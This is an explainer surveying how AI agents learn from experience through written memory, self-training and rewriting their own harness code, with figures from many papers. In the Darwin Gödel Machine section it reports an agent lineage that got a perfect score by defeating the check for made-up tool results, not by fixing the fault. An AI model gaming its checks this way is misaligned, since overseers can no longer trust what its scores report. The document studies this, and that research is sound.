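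The quality of the feedback also mattered more than the skill of the model interpreting it. With labels available, Zhang and colleagues tried three models as the reflector, and DeepSeek's accuracy on FiNER stayed between 76.6% and 78.5%. Removing the labels lowered accuracy by 7.2 points.

They also tested how much bad lessons in a playbook reduce accuracy by instructing the reflector to write harmful ones. When it did this at every fifth step, accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.1%. When it did so at every step, accuracy fell to 66.7%, below the score with no playbook. Occasional harmful lessons therefore did little damage, at least while the remaining lessons came from correct answers.

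### False lessons that never get tested

Some errors are harder to correct because they change what the agent does next. Du calls this self-reinforcing error and gives the example of an agent that wrongly concludes that a tool always fails with a certain setting. The agent stops using the tool with that setting, so it never sees the evidence that would prove it wrong.

This affects warnings more than recommendations. An agent that wrongly notes that a broken tool works will use the tool again and see it fail, but one that wrongly notes that a working tool is broken will avoid it and not discover the mistake. Suppose an agent has 100 good tools that each fail 5% of the time for unrelated reasons, such as a slow network. If it gives up on any tool that fails on first use, it will abandon about five of them. ACE's counters might not correct this either, because the generator may well mark the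 warning as helpful if the agent avoids the tool and finishes the task another way.

Zhao and colleagues found that agents often blame a failure on the wrong cause, which leads them to learn false lessons. A lesson can also be true in one situation and false in the next. These errors do more damage the longer an agent keeps its memory.

ERL offers some indirect evidence that lessons can limit what an agent learns later, even when they are true. In one version, the agent used its early lessons while it was still collecting new ones. It did better on the tasks it was learning from, but its lessons were less useful in the new universes, where it averaged 50.7% instead of 56.1%. Allard and colleagues suggest that an agent with guidance makes fewer of the basic mistakes that new tasks are likely to provoke, so it never writes lessons about them.

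One remedy is to tie every lesson to the episodes behind it. For example, an agent might have to cite three separate failures before it can record that a tool is unreliable. A person can then check the evidence, and the agent is less likely to generalise from one bad experience. Du argues for this but doesn't measure its effect. Du also notes that the cited episodes may be untypical. Citations also can't supply evidence that the agent never collected. To get that evidence, the agent has to retry the tool occasionally, which it would do if warnings expired.

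### Memory in products

Several coding agents already keep notes between sessions. The main sources on how they do this are their developers' documentation: Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, GitHub's *Copilot Memory* and OpenAI's *Memories*.

| Product | What it stores | Who can change it | On by default? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | Build commands, debugging insights, notes on the code's design, style preferences | The user, who can edit or delete the text files | Yes |
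| Copilot (GitHub) | Facts about a repository (a project's shared code), and users' preferences | Repository owners can review and delete the stored memories | Yes, for individual paid plans |
| Codex (OpenAI) | Preferences, workflows, project conventions, known pitfalls, and supporting evidence from earlier sessions | The user can inspect the files, but OpenAI advises against relying on hand edits | No |

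Claude Code keeps its own notes, separate from the instructions people write for it. The model decides what to save, partly from the user's corrections, a form of external feedback that most of the experiments lacked. Claude Code stores the notes on the user's computer, with one folder per project. At the start of each session it loads only the first 200 lines or 25 kilobytes of the main file, and opens the more detailed files when it needs them. Anthropic warns that Claude treats both the notes and the written instructions as context and may not always follow them. OpenAI likewise advises teams to keep any rule that must always apply in their own documents, not in Codex's memory.

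Codex writes its notes in the background after a session has been idle for a while. An optional setting excludes sessions that used web search or other outside tools, which would help keep unreliable web text out of its lasting notes. Another feature builds memories from what is on the user's screen. According to OpenAI's *Chronicle*, users can edit or delete these memories but shouldn't add new ones by hand.

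Copilot comes closest to applying the remedy of citing evidence. It stores each fact about a repository with a pointer to the code that supports it, and checks that code again before using the fact. Rereading the code is a good test of a claim such as "this project keeps its settings in one file", but a much weaker test of advice about how to work, which may have been wrong from the start. GitHub (2026) announced in January that Copilot also deletes memories automatically after 28 days. Two months later, GitHub turned memory on by default for individual subscribers (*Copilot Memory now on by default for Pro and Pro+ users*, 2026). Copilot's coding agent, code reviewer and command-line tool share memories, so a mistake by one could spread to the others.

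Anthropic also offers developers a way to tidy up the memory of agents they run on its servers. Anthropic's *Dreams* explains that agents' notes gradually fill with duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries. A "dream" is a job in which a model reads the notes along with up to 100 past sessions, then writes a new, reorganised set of notes. The model merges duplicates, replaces old information and adds patterns it finds across sessions.

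Dreaming rewrites the notes in full, which caused context collapse in Dynamic Cheatsheet, but it leaves the originals untouched, so a developer can compare the two versions and discard a bad rewrite. Developers can also let dreaming update the memory without review, according to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026). The same announcement reports that completion rates rose about sixfold in tests by Harvey, a company that makes AI for lawyers, but it doesn't give the starting rate or describe the tasks.

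## Training a model on its own experience

A playbook helps only while it is in the agent's context. Fine-tuning, which trains an existing model further on chosen examples, can build the same lesson into the weights, so the model acts on it without the playbook. When the examples come from the model's own attempts, the training process needs a way to choose which ones to learn from. A bad lesson learned this way is harder to correct than a bad entry in a written memory, because nobody can find it by reading the weights.

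### Keeping the solutions that reach the right answer

*STaR* (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022), short for Self-Taught Reasoner, set the pattern for most later methods. It needs many questions with known answers but only about ten worked solutions.

1. The model reads the worked solutions, then writes its reasoning and an answer for every training question.
2. A program keeps the attempts whose answer matches the known one.
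3. The model retries the questions it got wrong, this time with the correct answer in the prompt as a hint. If the new reasoning ends in that answer, the program keeps it and deletes the hint.
4. The researchers fine-tune the original model on everything the program kept, and the resulting model starts the next round.

The goal is to maximise the expected number of right answers:

> *J* = Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) ],  summed over the training questions

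Here *ŷ* is the model's answer, *y* is the known one, and 1( ) equals 1 if they match and 0 if they don't. The gradient, which gives the direction in which to change the weights, is

> ∇*J* = Σ E[ 1(*ŷ* = *y*) × ∇ log *p*(*r*, *ŷ* | *x*) ]

where *x* is the question and *r* is the reasoning. The last term makes an attempt more likely. Wrong attempts get multiplied by zero, which has the same effect as filtering them out. Right attempts become more likely in full, including their reasoning, which the formula never checks.

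Suppose the model answers 100 questions with five options each, reasoning soundly on 40 and guessing on the other 60. A fifth of the guesses, 12, will be right by luck, so a program that keeps every attempt with a correct answer will keep 52, and 23% of those will contain bad reasoning. A judge that accepted every good attempt and a fifth of the bad ones would give the same result. With yes-or-no questions, 30 guesses would succeed and 43% of the kept attempts would be bad. In one common type of lucky success, the model claimed without giving a reason that the question implied the answer. Training on such an attempt teaches the model to argue that way.

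Taking more samples makes the model more likely to reach a right answer by chance. If it guesses at random ten times on a five-option question, it has an 89% chance of being right at least once. Zelikman and colleagues tried taking more samples, and more random ones, instead of using the hints, and the resulting models were consistently worse.

GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, scored 36.6% on CommonsenseQA with only worked examples in its prompt and 60.0% after ordinary fine-tuning on the answers. STaR with hints raised this to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3 about 30 times larger. People also slightly preferred the trained model's reasoning to its earlier reasoning on questions it had already got right before training, so the attempts that reached the right answer by luck didn't outweigh the well-reasoned ones. On GSM8K, accuracy rose only from 3.1% to 10.7%. The older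 GPT-2 couldn't improve this way even on addition, because it produced too few right answers to learn from.

Improving accuracy can also worsen calibration. *EpiCaR* (2026) describes this loss of calibration as often large in STaR-style training. This is likely because the training set contains only successful answers, so the model is never trained to express doubt.

### Repairing failed attempts

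STaR uses hints to learn from failures on questions with short answers, but an agent's failed trajectory is harder to correct. Reinforced Self-Training (ReST), a 2023 method, scores a model's samples with a fixed external reward and trains on the best ones, so the failures go unused. *Re-ReST* (Dou, Yang and colleagues, 2024) added a second model to correct them.

The agent makes three attempts at each training task. If one fails, a repair model reads it along with the feedback, such as a failed unit test, and writes a corrected attempt. The corrected attempt is added to the training data only if it passes the same check. The repair model is also trained, on pairs of wrong and right attempts at the same task. After training, the agent works without the repair model or feedback.

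| Test | Before training | Trained on its own successes | Trained on successes and repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, Llama 2 13B | 20.0% | 27.6% | 29.6% |
| ALFWorld, Llama 2 7B | 8.9% | 37.3% | 51.4% |

The extra 2 points on HotpotQA could be chance, since there were only 500 test questions. The gain on ALFWorld is much clearer, and it came on 134 environments the agent had not trained in. In both cases the feedback was reliable because it came from an answer key or the simulator.

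### Letting the model grade its own training data

Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, replaced the outside score with the model's own judgement. They first fine-tuned Llama 2, with 70 billion weights, on 3,200 human-written answers and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. After that, the people supplied no more labels. In each round:

1. A separate, fixed model writes new requests.
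2. The model being trained gives four answers to each request.
3. The same model grades every answer out of five, three times, and the program averages the grades.
4. The program pairs the best and worst answers, and training makes the model more likely to give the better one and less likely to give the worse one. This technique is called direct preference optimisation (DPO).

Training on the best answers alone didn't help. The model needed the comparison with a worse one.

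| Measure | First model | Second model | Third model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins against GPT-4 Turbo | 9.9% | 15.4% | 20.4% |
| Agreement with people on which of two answers is better | 78.7% | 80.4% | 81.7% |
| Length of answers, compared with the first model | 1 | 1.4 | 2.3 |
| GSM8K | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.7% |
| Natural Questions, factual questions | 35.5% | 33.1% | 31.9% |

The first model had learned only from the human examples, so the changes from left to right come from two rounds of self-grading. Both the answers and the grading improved, although the model received no new examples of how to grade. But GPT-4 decided the wins, and language models tend to prefer long answers. A blind comparison by the researchers themselves also showed improvement, but it covered only 50 requests. The gains were small or absent in mathematics and logic. Yuan and colleagues suggest that the method mostly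 helps a model use knowledge it already has.

When the grader is wrong, training builds its mistake into the model that grades the next round. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) ran self-rewarding training for four rounds and measured how often the grader agreed with people. On one measure, agreement rose from 63.0% to 64.1%, fell to 60.2%, and ended at 61.5%.

The proposed remedy gives the model a third job, grading its own grading. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey, explains that if the grader stops improving while the answers keep changing, its feedback becomes less useful and the model can learn to exploit the grader's weaknesses. Adding this job raised agreement to 66.6% in the second round, but agreement fell to 63.0% by the fourth. Because the same model does all three jobs, known answers, test results or new human rankings are safer sources of feedback.

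### Losing variety over repeated rounds

Repeated filtering also narrows what a model produces, even if every answer it keeps is right. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 60% of the time and by an unusual one 40% of the time. Both work, but the judge accepts 90% of the common solutions and only 60% of the unusual ones. If the model then learns to match what the judge accepted, the common method's share grows each round:

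> 60% → 69% → 77% → 84%

After three rounds, the unusual method has fallen from 40% to 16%, and the judge has fewer real alternatives to choose from. Song and colleagues' models also lost variety when trained on their own filtered answers.

Without hints, STaR can learn nothing from questions the model always gets wrong, so the model eventually stops solving new ones. *RL-STaR* (2024) lists several later versions of STaR that address parts of this problem. B-STaR balances trying new kinds of attempt against repeating ones that already work, and V-STaR uses wrong solutions as well as correct ones to train a separate checker.

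Even an unfiltered random sample of a model's own output loses variety. If a model gives some answer 1% of the time, there is a 37% chance that the answer won't appear in a sample of 100. A model trained to copy that sample may never give that answer again. Over many rounds of training, rare answers disappear and random errors accumulate. Researchers call this model collapse.

Zelikman and colleagues saw something similar on addition when they sampled more randomly, even though they still filtered by the final answer. The model's written working became meaningless, and the model stopped improving. Stricter checks help, and so does starting each round of training from the original model, as STaR does, which limits how far errors can build up. Keeping some of the original data in the training data prevents rare answers from disappearing.

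### Moving a written lesson into the weights

The methods so far teach a model to repeat good attempts. Context distillation teaches it to act as if it were still reading a lesson after the lesson is removed. One copy of the model, the "teacher", has the lesson in its context, and another, the "student", doesn't. Training changes the student until its choices match the teacher's.

The usual measure of the mismatch is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

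> KL(student ‖ teacher) = Σ student(*w*) × log( student(*w*) / teacher(*w*) )

The sum runs over every possible next token *w*. It is zero if the two give every token the same probability. *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026) averages this over all the tokens in a response *y* that the student wrote to a task *x*, with the lesson *c* visible only to the teacher:

> loss = average over *t* of KL( student(· | *x*, *y* before *t*) ‖ teacher(· | *c*, *x*, *y* before *t*) )

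Take the agent that forgot about null passwords. With the lesson in its context, it runs a null-password test 80% of the time and reports that it has finished 20% of the time. Without the lesson, the figures are 30% and 70%. If these are the only two options, then

> KL = 0.3 × ln(0.3/0.8) + 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.2) ≈ 0.58

If training raises the student's chance of running the test to 70%, the divergence falls to about 0.03, and the agent usually runs the test without being told.

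It matters whether the student or the teacher writes the training text. In *On-Policy Context Distillation for Language Models*, Ye, Dong and colleagues (2026) had the student write it, so the student trained on situations that its own choices led to. This gave higher accuracy than the methods they compared it with and better preserved the model's abilities outside the training tasks. *Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (2026) instead averages over what the teacher would do. Measuring this average directly would require new runs in the environment, which can be slow or expensive, so the method approximates it with one-step branches that need no further interaction.

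Neither formula includes a score, so if the lesson wrongly claims that a tool is broken, the student will learn to avoid the tool as reliably as it would learn something true. Deleting the lesson after training won't help, because the student no longer reads it.

### Attempt, reflect, retry, absorb

One safeguard is to train a model on a lesson only after the lesson has worked. *Experiential Reinforcement Learning* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines a Reflexion-style retry with training. It is unrelated to Allard and colleagues' similarly named system for written guidelines.

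1. The model attempts a task and gets feedback and a reward.
2. If the reward is low, the model writes a reflection. It can also read past reflections that led to successful retries.
3. It tries again with the new reflection in its context.
4. Reinforcement learning trains the model on both attempts and on the reflection, which earns the same reward as the retry.
5. The model trains to produce the successful retry from the task alone, without the reflection.

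The last step has its own loss:

> loss = −E[ 1(*r*₂ > 0) × log *p*(*y*₂ | *x*) ]

Here *y*₂ is the retry and *r*₂ is its reward. A retry with zero reward has no effect in this step. SCoRe also rewards a second attempt, but it trains a model to revise, whereas this step is meant to make revision unnecessary.

The researchers tested the method on HotpotQA and two small grid games, FrozenLake and Sokoban, without telling the models the games' rules. They compared it with ordinary GRPO, which got ten attempts per task. The new method got five first attempts and five retries, so the totals were about equal.

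| Model and test | GRPO | Full method | Without written reflection | Without stored reflections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, FrozenLake | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.60 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3 4B, HotpotQA | 0.45 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.56 |
| Qwen3 4B, Sokoban | 0.06 | 0.87 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| Olmo 3 7B, FrozenLake | 0.39 | 0.66 | 0.54 | 0.64 |
| Olmo 3 7B, HotpotQA | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Olmo 3 7B, Sokoban | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.24 |

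The figures are average rewards, with a maximum of 1. Most of Qwen's large gain on Sokoban didn't require a written reflection, since an agent that only saw its first attempt and tried again reached 0.59. But reflection helped in every row, and without it the method did worse than GRPO on FrozenLake with Qwen.

Storing reflections for later tasks was less useful, and in one case, Olmo on Sokoban, it may have done harm. Shi and colleagues suggest that a model that reflects poorly can save a mistaken reflection early and keep reusing it. When they stopped carrying reflections over between tasks, the score rose from 0.20 to 0.24, but a difference that small could be due to chance.

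### Learning to recover from errors

Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Reflex*, apply the same idea to tool failures such as timeouts and error messages. They built 557 simulated environments with working tools and made the tools fail at random, using types of failure found in 24,510 real error messages. Nine models attempted tasks in these environments. An analysing model then compared the successful attempts with the failed ones and wrote 1,170 lessons on how to recover from tool failures.

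The next stage turned these lessons into training examples for Qwen3 8B. For one type of example, a program restored the environment to the moment just before an agent's first mistake, showed Qwen the relevant lesson, and let it continue. If a verifier confirmed that Qwen had completed the task, the program saved the continuation without the lesson. Other examples restarted the whole task or included a correction from a simulated user.

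A final stage combines reinforcement learning with context distillation. The model acts without the lesson, then scores the same actions with the lesson in its context. Training favours the actions that the lesson makes more likely, so the model gets feedback on individual actions as well as on the final result.

Across five tests of tool use, Qwen3 8B's average score rose from 40.2 to 58.6, compared with 53.6 for the best earlier training method. Reflexion and ExpeL, which give the model written reflections or rules to read while it works, scored only 44.7 and 37.9. On a noisy set of customer-service tasks, the score rose from 20.2 to 45.9. Removing any one component lowered that score by between 1.4 and 4.6 points, so no single component explains most of the gain.

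The method is only partly self-improvement. The saved actions are Qwen's own, but some lessons came from comparing the work of much larger models, the largest with 284 billion weights. Dong and colleagues don't report how well the method works with lessons from Qwen's attempts alone.

### Training only on explanations

Most of these methods train a model to repeat particular actions. Light, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Shockingly Simple Self-Retrospection Improves Agentic Models Without RL*, tested whether a model's actions would improve if it trained only on explaining what it had done. After each attempt at fixing a software bug, the model writes a "retrospection" about an important decision, the evidence for or against it, and when the lesson applies. Training then makes that text more likely:

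> loss = −average of log *p*(next token of the retrospection | the recorded attempt, the retrospection so far)

The attempt is part of the input, but the model doesn't train to reproduce it. Later attempts include no stored text, so any improvement has to come from the weights.

The researchers compared this with GRPO, starting from Qwen3.5 4B and using the same 767 training problems. On the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, the original model solved 44.2%. It solved 49.2% after 20 updates on retrospections and 48.0% after 40 updates of GRPO. The 1.2-point lead is well within the margin of error, but the new method completed 40 updates in 4.3 hours, compared with 8.3 for GRPO, and used about half as many attempts. On the harder SWE-bench Pro, GRPO reached 25.3%. The paper gives two figures for the new method, 26.8% in its abstract and 29.0% in its main text.

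The model did equally well when it wasn't told whether its attempt had passed the final tests, though it could still see the results of tests it had run itself. Each explanation drew on a new attempt and on evidence from outside the model, which helps explain why training on unfiltered explanations didn't lead to collapse.

Training also seemed to favour correct steps over incorrect ones, as labelled by GPT-6 Astra in a set of recorded attempts. After ten updates, 32% of correct steps had become more likely, compared with 21% of incorrect ones. With GRPO, the figures were 44% and 45%. The content of the explanations also affected behaviour. When the prompt asked how the model could have solved the task more directly, later attempts took 13% fewer turns.

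The researchers also trained the model on single tasks that it had failed in all 64 attempts. Its success rate rose to 1.75% on one task and 3.29% on another. These increases may be real learning, but a model that already succeeded 1.75% of the time would fail 64 times in a row about a third of the time.

Improvement levelled off after about 20 training updates. Light and colleagues think the retrospections became repetitive as the model returned to familiar tasks. Adding new tasks is the obvious remedy. The researchers also found that four retrospections per attempt worked better than two or eight when the total number of retrospections stayed the same.

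### Writing its own training data

A model can also learn from a document, rather than from an attempt at a task, by writing its own training examples. Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) call these examples a "self-edit" in *Self-Adapting Language Models*. In their method, SEAL, a self-edit sometimes also includes settings such as how long to train. *Search over Self-Edit Strategies for LLM Adaptation* (2026) defines the term more broadly, as any procedure a system can run to change itself to do a task better.

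SEAL has an inner and an outer loop. In the inner loop, the model reads a passage, writes a list of facts that follow from it (a "self-edit"), and trains on that list. The updated model then answers questions about the passage without seeing it. In the outer loop, the researchers compare five self-edits for each passage and train the model to write self-edits like the one that led to the best answers. This is a version of ReST in which the outputs the model learns to imitate are themselves training data.

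| What Qwen2.5 7B trained on | One passage at a time | 200 passages together |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 32.7% | 32.7% |
| The passage | 33.5% | 32.2% |
| The passage and its own notes | 39.7% | 41.0% |
| The passage and notes by GPT-4.1 | 46.3% | 39.4% |
| The passage and its own notes, after SEAL | 47.0% | 43.8% |

Training on the passage itself taught the model almost nothing, while training on a restatement in simple facts helped a lot. After two rounds of the outer loop, the model's notes worked as well as those written by GPT-4.1, a much stronger model. In a separate test on visual puzzles, SEAL chose how to vary the examples and how to train on them, and its success rate rose from 20% to 72.5%. However, the test used only eight puzzles, which the researchers had selected because the model could solve them with the right settings.

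Each self-edit takes 30 to 45 seconds to test, because the program has to train and evaluate a model. Two rounds with 50 passages and five self-edits each would take between four and six hours if run one after another. The method also needs good questions about every passage. Zweiger and colleagues suggest that the model could write them, but then its self-edits would be tested on its own questions.

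SEAL also shows how new training can erase old knowledge, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. The researchers trained the model on one passage after another and retested it on the earlier ones after each update. Its accuracy on them gradually fell but never collapsed completely. They propose penalising self-edits that damage earlier knowledge, or limiting updates to changes that preserve it, but didn't test either. The drop from 35.5% to 31.9% on factual questions in self-rewarding training may be a milder case of the same problem. Ye and colleagues' results suggest that training on text the student writes can reduce forgetting.

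### Written lessons compared with new weights

Lessons in text and lessons in weights have nearly opposite strengths.

| | Written lessons | Changed weights |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of learning | A few model calls per lesson | Many attempts and a training run |
| Cost of use | The agent reads them on every task | None |
| Durability | They last until an edit removes them, and another model can read them | They last until later training overwrites them, and they stay with one model |
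| Readability | Anyone can check them | People have to test the behaviour |
| Reversal | Delete the entry | Restore an earlier copy and lose everything learned since |

Light and colleagues put the cost of one 40-update GRPO run at about $500, even for a model with only 4 billion weights. Having an agent read a long list of lessons can also become expensive, so training makes more sense for lessons the agent needs constantly. Low-rank adaptation makes training easier to undo because it keeps the new weights separate from the old ones, so someone can remove a whole round of training, but not a single bad lesson within it.

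*Evolutionary System Prompt Learning for Reinforcement Learning in LLMs* (Zhang, Chen and Stadie, 2026) combines reinforcement learning with the evolution of system prompts. The method keeps a population of system prompts, each a list of problem-solving rules. In every round, the model attempts the same problems under several prompts, and the method uses the results to update both the model's weights and the prompts.

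To update the weights, the method compares each attempt with others under the same prompt:

> advantage = reward of the attempt − average reward under that prompt

Subtracting each prompt's own average reward keeps gains that come from a helpful prompt out of the weight updates. To update the prompts, the method ranks them by average reward and keeps a running rating of each, similar to a chess rating. A fixed copy of the model then reads the best prompt's successes and failures and edits that prompt's rules. Results were worse when the copy still in training did the editing.

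| Test | Weights only | Prompts and weights |
|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 | 56.3% | 60.6% |
| HMMT 2025, competition mathematics | 50.0% | 52.7% |
| BeyondAIME, after training on easier problems | 38.8% | 45.1% |
| Answering questions with a search tool | 44.2% | 48.6% |

The mathematics results are for DeepSeek-V3.1 and the search results for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b. The search test had only 64 questions, so the gain there is about three questions. The BeyondAIME result is stronger because it held up across repeated runs and when the weights-only method got as much computation. Changing only the prompts beat changing only the weights on AIME and BeyondAIME, but did much worse on search, at 34.0%. Zhang and colleagues suggest that prompts are better for facts and rules that people can state, and weights for skills that come from practice.

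Some of the rules were wrong. One gave a formula for the largest number that always divides a certain kind of product. For the product of four consecutive whole numbers, the formula gives 12, but the right answer is 24. Anyone who reads the prompt can find that mistake with a simple example and correct the rule, as the researchers did.

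## Agents that rewrite their own code and tools

The harness around a model consists of prompts and ordinary program code. An agent that can write software can edit that code. Unlike a rewritten prompt, such an edit can give the agent a new tool.

### What a harness change can do

The survey *The Path to Recursive Self-Improving Agents* (2026) lists planning, managing long contexts and handling failures among a harness's functions, along with supplying tools and memory. Doing any of these better can improve an agent's results without changing the model.

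In *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), an agent rewrote its own file-editing tool. The original tool could only show or overwrite whole files, so changing one line meant writing out the entire file again. The new version takes a piece of old text and its replacement, and makes no change if the old text is missing or appears more than once. The same model could then make a small change without putting the rest of the file at risk.

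Many such changes together can have a large effect. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 19.0% of 200 software tasks in the original harness and 59.5% in the final one.

Researchers call the automated search for such changes harness evolution. In *StarHarness* (2026), the model's weights and the benchmark stay fixed. A coding agent reads the current harness and records of past runs, then proposes a patch. A program checks that the patched harness works, scores it, and keeps it only if the score has improved. The danger is that the harness fills up with fixes that help only on the tasks used in the search. *HarnessCompass* (2026) therefore restricts what the agent may edit, so that its changes will also work on other tasks. The right changes also depend on the model. In an experiment in *Hierarchical Self-Improvement* (2026), different models started from the same harness and modified it in completely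 different ways.

### How the Darwin Gödel Machine works

The Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) keeps every working agent it produces, including poor ones, in an archive. At the start, the archive holds one simple agent, with a tool for running commands and the tool for editing files. Each iteration has five steps:

1. A program picks a parent from the archive, favouring agents with high scores and few working children.
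2. A separate model, OpenAI's o1, reads the parent's code and the record of a task it failed. It proposes one general improvement, written like a feature request for a software project.
3. The parent carries out the request on a copy of its own code. The result is a child agent.
4. The child attempts 10 coding tasks. If it can still edit code, it attempts 50 more. On SWE-bench, the strongest candidates go on to 200 in total.
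5. The program adds the child to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, whatever its score.

The chance of picking an agent in step 1 is proportional to

> weight = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−10(*a* − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + *n*)

where *a* is the agent's score and *n* is its number of working children. An agent that scores 50% and has four children gets a weight of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. One that scores 30% and has no children gets about 0.12, so the weaker agent is slightly more likely to be the next parent.

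The feedback in this loop is strong because, in the SWE-bench runs, o1 sees the official tests for the failed task and their results, which the agent never sees while working. Zhang and colleagues told o1 to propose only general improvements, and they found no sign of memorised solutions when they read the agents' changes.

### What 80 iterations achieved

On SWE-bench Verified, the best agent's score rose from 20.0% to 50.0%. On Polyglot, a set of programming tasks in several languages, it rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used in the search, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. Hu and Tang's analysis would predict a drop like the one from 38.0% to 30.7% when a loop picks its winner by score. The SWE-bench figure has no similar full-benchmark check, so it may also be somewhat high.

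Zhang and colleagues then removed parts of the method:

| Version | SWE-bench | Polyglot |
|---|---|---|
| Original agent, before any changes | 20.0% | 14.0% |
| Full DGM | 50.0% | 38.0% |
| The original agent makes every change | 39.0% | 28.0% |
| No archive; the latest working agent is always the parent | 23.0% | 14.0% |
| The best agent so far is always the parent | 39.7% | 30.0% |

Self-modification accounts for 11 of the 30 points gained on SWE-bench, since an unchanging agent that kept editing its descendants gained 19. The archive mattered more. Without it, a bad edit damaged the agent that had to make the next one, and the search made almost no progress. Always choosing the best agent also hurt results, because useful changes sometimes come through worse agents. The best SWE-bench agent's ancestors include two that scored lower than their parents.

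Three runs of the full method on Polyglot averaged 40.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.3 points, so its lead there is unlikely to be luck. But the full method also had a larger budget. A full run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost about $22,000, while the versions without self-modification or without the archive cost about $10,000 each.

Some of the improvement may also come from extra computation. One change built repeated sampling into the harness by having the agent attempt a task several times and a model choose the best attempt. A fair test would give the original agent the same number of attempts. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* found that five plain attempts beat an evolved harness on command-line tasks.

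### The same harness with other models

Zhang and colleagues put other models into the original and final harnesses without any further search.

| Benchmark and new model | Original harness | Final harness |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 19.0% | 59.5% |
| SWE-bench, o3-mini | 23.0% | 33.0% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 32.0% | 33.3% |
| Polyglot, Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 35.6% | 36.8% |

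Zhang and colleagues conclude that the improvements work across models. The SWE-bench harness did, but the Polyglot harness, which had more than doubled o3-mini's score, added only about a point to either Claude model's score. It may have mostly fixed problems that o3-mini had and Claude didn't. All these models are now old, and Zhang and colleagues observe that stronger models can work with simpler harnesses on current coding benchmarks.

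### Proof and experiment

The DGM takes its name from a much stricter design. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program with two parts, one that acts in the world and one that searches for proofs. The search looks for a new piece of code together with a proof of this statement:

> rewriting now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is

Utility here is typically the total reward from now until the end of the machine's life. The utility of keeping the current program includes the option of searching longer and finding a better rewrite. A proof therefore shows that making the rewrite now has higher utility than waiting for an alternative, and Schmidhuber concludes that the machine can't get stuck on a change that is good only in the short term.

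To prove anything, the machine needs axioms describing its hardware, its rewards, its own starting code and how its environment may behave. For a coding agent, somebody would have to derive from such axioms how a language model will respond to a new editing tool on tasks it hasn't seen, and nobody knows how to do that. Even with unlimited computing power, the machine would have to ignore some real improvements, because Gödel's theorem implies that any consistent system able to express arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable.

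The DGM replaces the Gödel machine's proof with a benchmark run, so it can try any change, but a better score is only evidence that the change helps. In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues scored agents on how well they stopped a model from reporting tool results it had made up. One lineage reached a perfect score by defeating the check that detected the fault, without fixing the fault. The researchers had hidden the checking code from the agents, and this happened more often when they didn't hide it. A proof wouldn't necessarily have prevented this, because a Gödel machine proves only that a change raises utility as someone has defined it.

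### Improving at a task and improving at improving

The DGM treats coding ability as a measure of an agent's ability to improve itself, because editing an agent is a coding task. This assumption is reasonable for software, but an agent that gets better at writing poetry probably doesn't get better at editing its own code.

Even in software, an agent that scores well may produce poor descendants, while a weaker agent may have a habit, such as testing every edit, that helps all its descendants. Ren and colleagues describe a successor to the DGM, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, that guides its search by measuring productivity across an agent's whole line of descent.

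To show that a system has become better at improving, an experiment has to change the improver and keep everything else the same: the starting agent, the tasks, the scoring and the number of tries. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, define such a measure:

> imp@*k* = test score of the best agent made in *k* tries − test score of the starting agent

The improver stays fixed during the *k* tries, so the measure doesn't include any gains from the improver changing itself. The researchers pick the best agent by its score on separate validation tasks.

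### Systems that change their improver

*Hyperagents* extends the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM) by putting two agents in one editable program. The task agent does the work, and the meta agent can rewrite both the task agent and itself. This design removes the DGM's hand-written procedure for choosing what to change.

In five runs, the system learned to predict whether conferences had accepted research papers and to design rewards for training a simulated robot. Its median accuracy on the papers was 71%, compared with 59% for a DGM that people had adapted to the task, but the difference wasn't statistically significant. When the meta agent couldn't change, the median accuracy was zero. On Polyglot, the system did about as well as the DGM.

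The researchers then moved the evolved agents to a new job, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems, and measured imp@50.

| What came from the earlier runs | Median imp@50 |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.00 |
| The task agent | 0.10 |
| The meta agent | 0.62 |
| Both | 0.63 |

This is good evidence that the meta agent had learned something general about improving agents. In earlier runs it had built a record of which versions scored best and a memory of what it had tried and why. The size of the gain is harder to interpret, because the starting agent scored zero for not giving its answers in the required format, and part of the gain came from fixing that.

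Tao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Skill∞*, store the improvement procedure as a skill, a folder of instructions and scripts that an agent opens when it judges them useful. An ordinary skill explains how to do a task. A "meta-skill" explains how to improve skills, by diagnosing failures, proposing revisions and sending each one to an independent reviewer. The agent also applies the meta-skill to itself. A revised meta-skill earns a score for the improvements it produces:

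> score of a meta-skill = average of (task score after optimisation − task score before)

The agent produces skills by following a procedure called a meta-skill. It can rewrite all of this procedure, including how it reviews and selects candidates, but it can't change the scoring. On 83 tasks with GPT-6 Luna, skills produced by the rewritten meta-skill reached a pass rate of 60.7%. Skills produced by the original reached 55.9%, about the same as skills written by people (56.4%). The gain from rewriting the meta-skill amounts to about four tasks, so it needs confirmation on a larger set.

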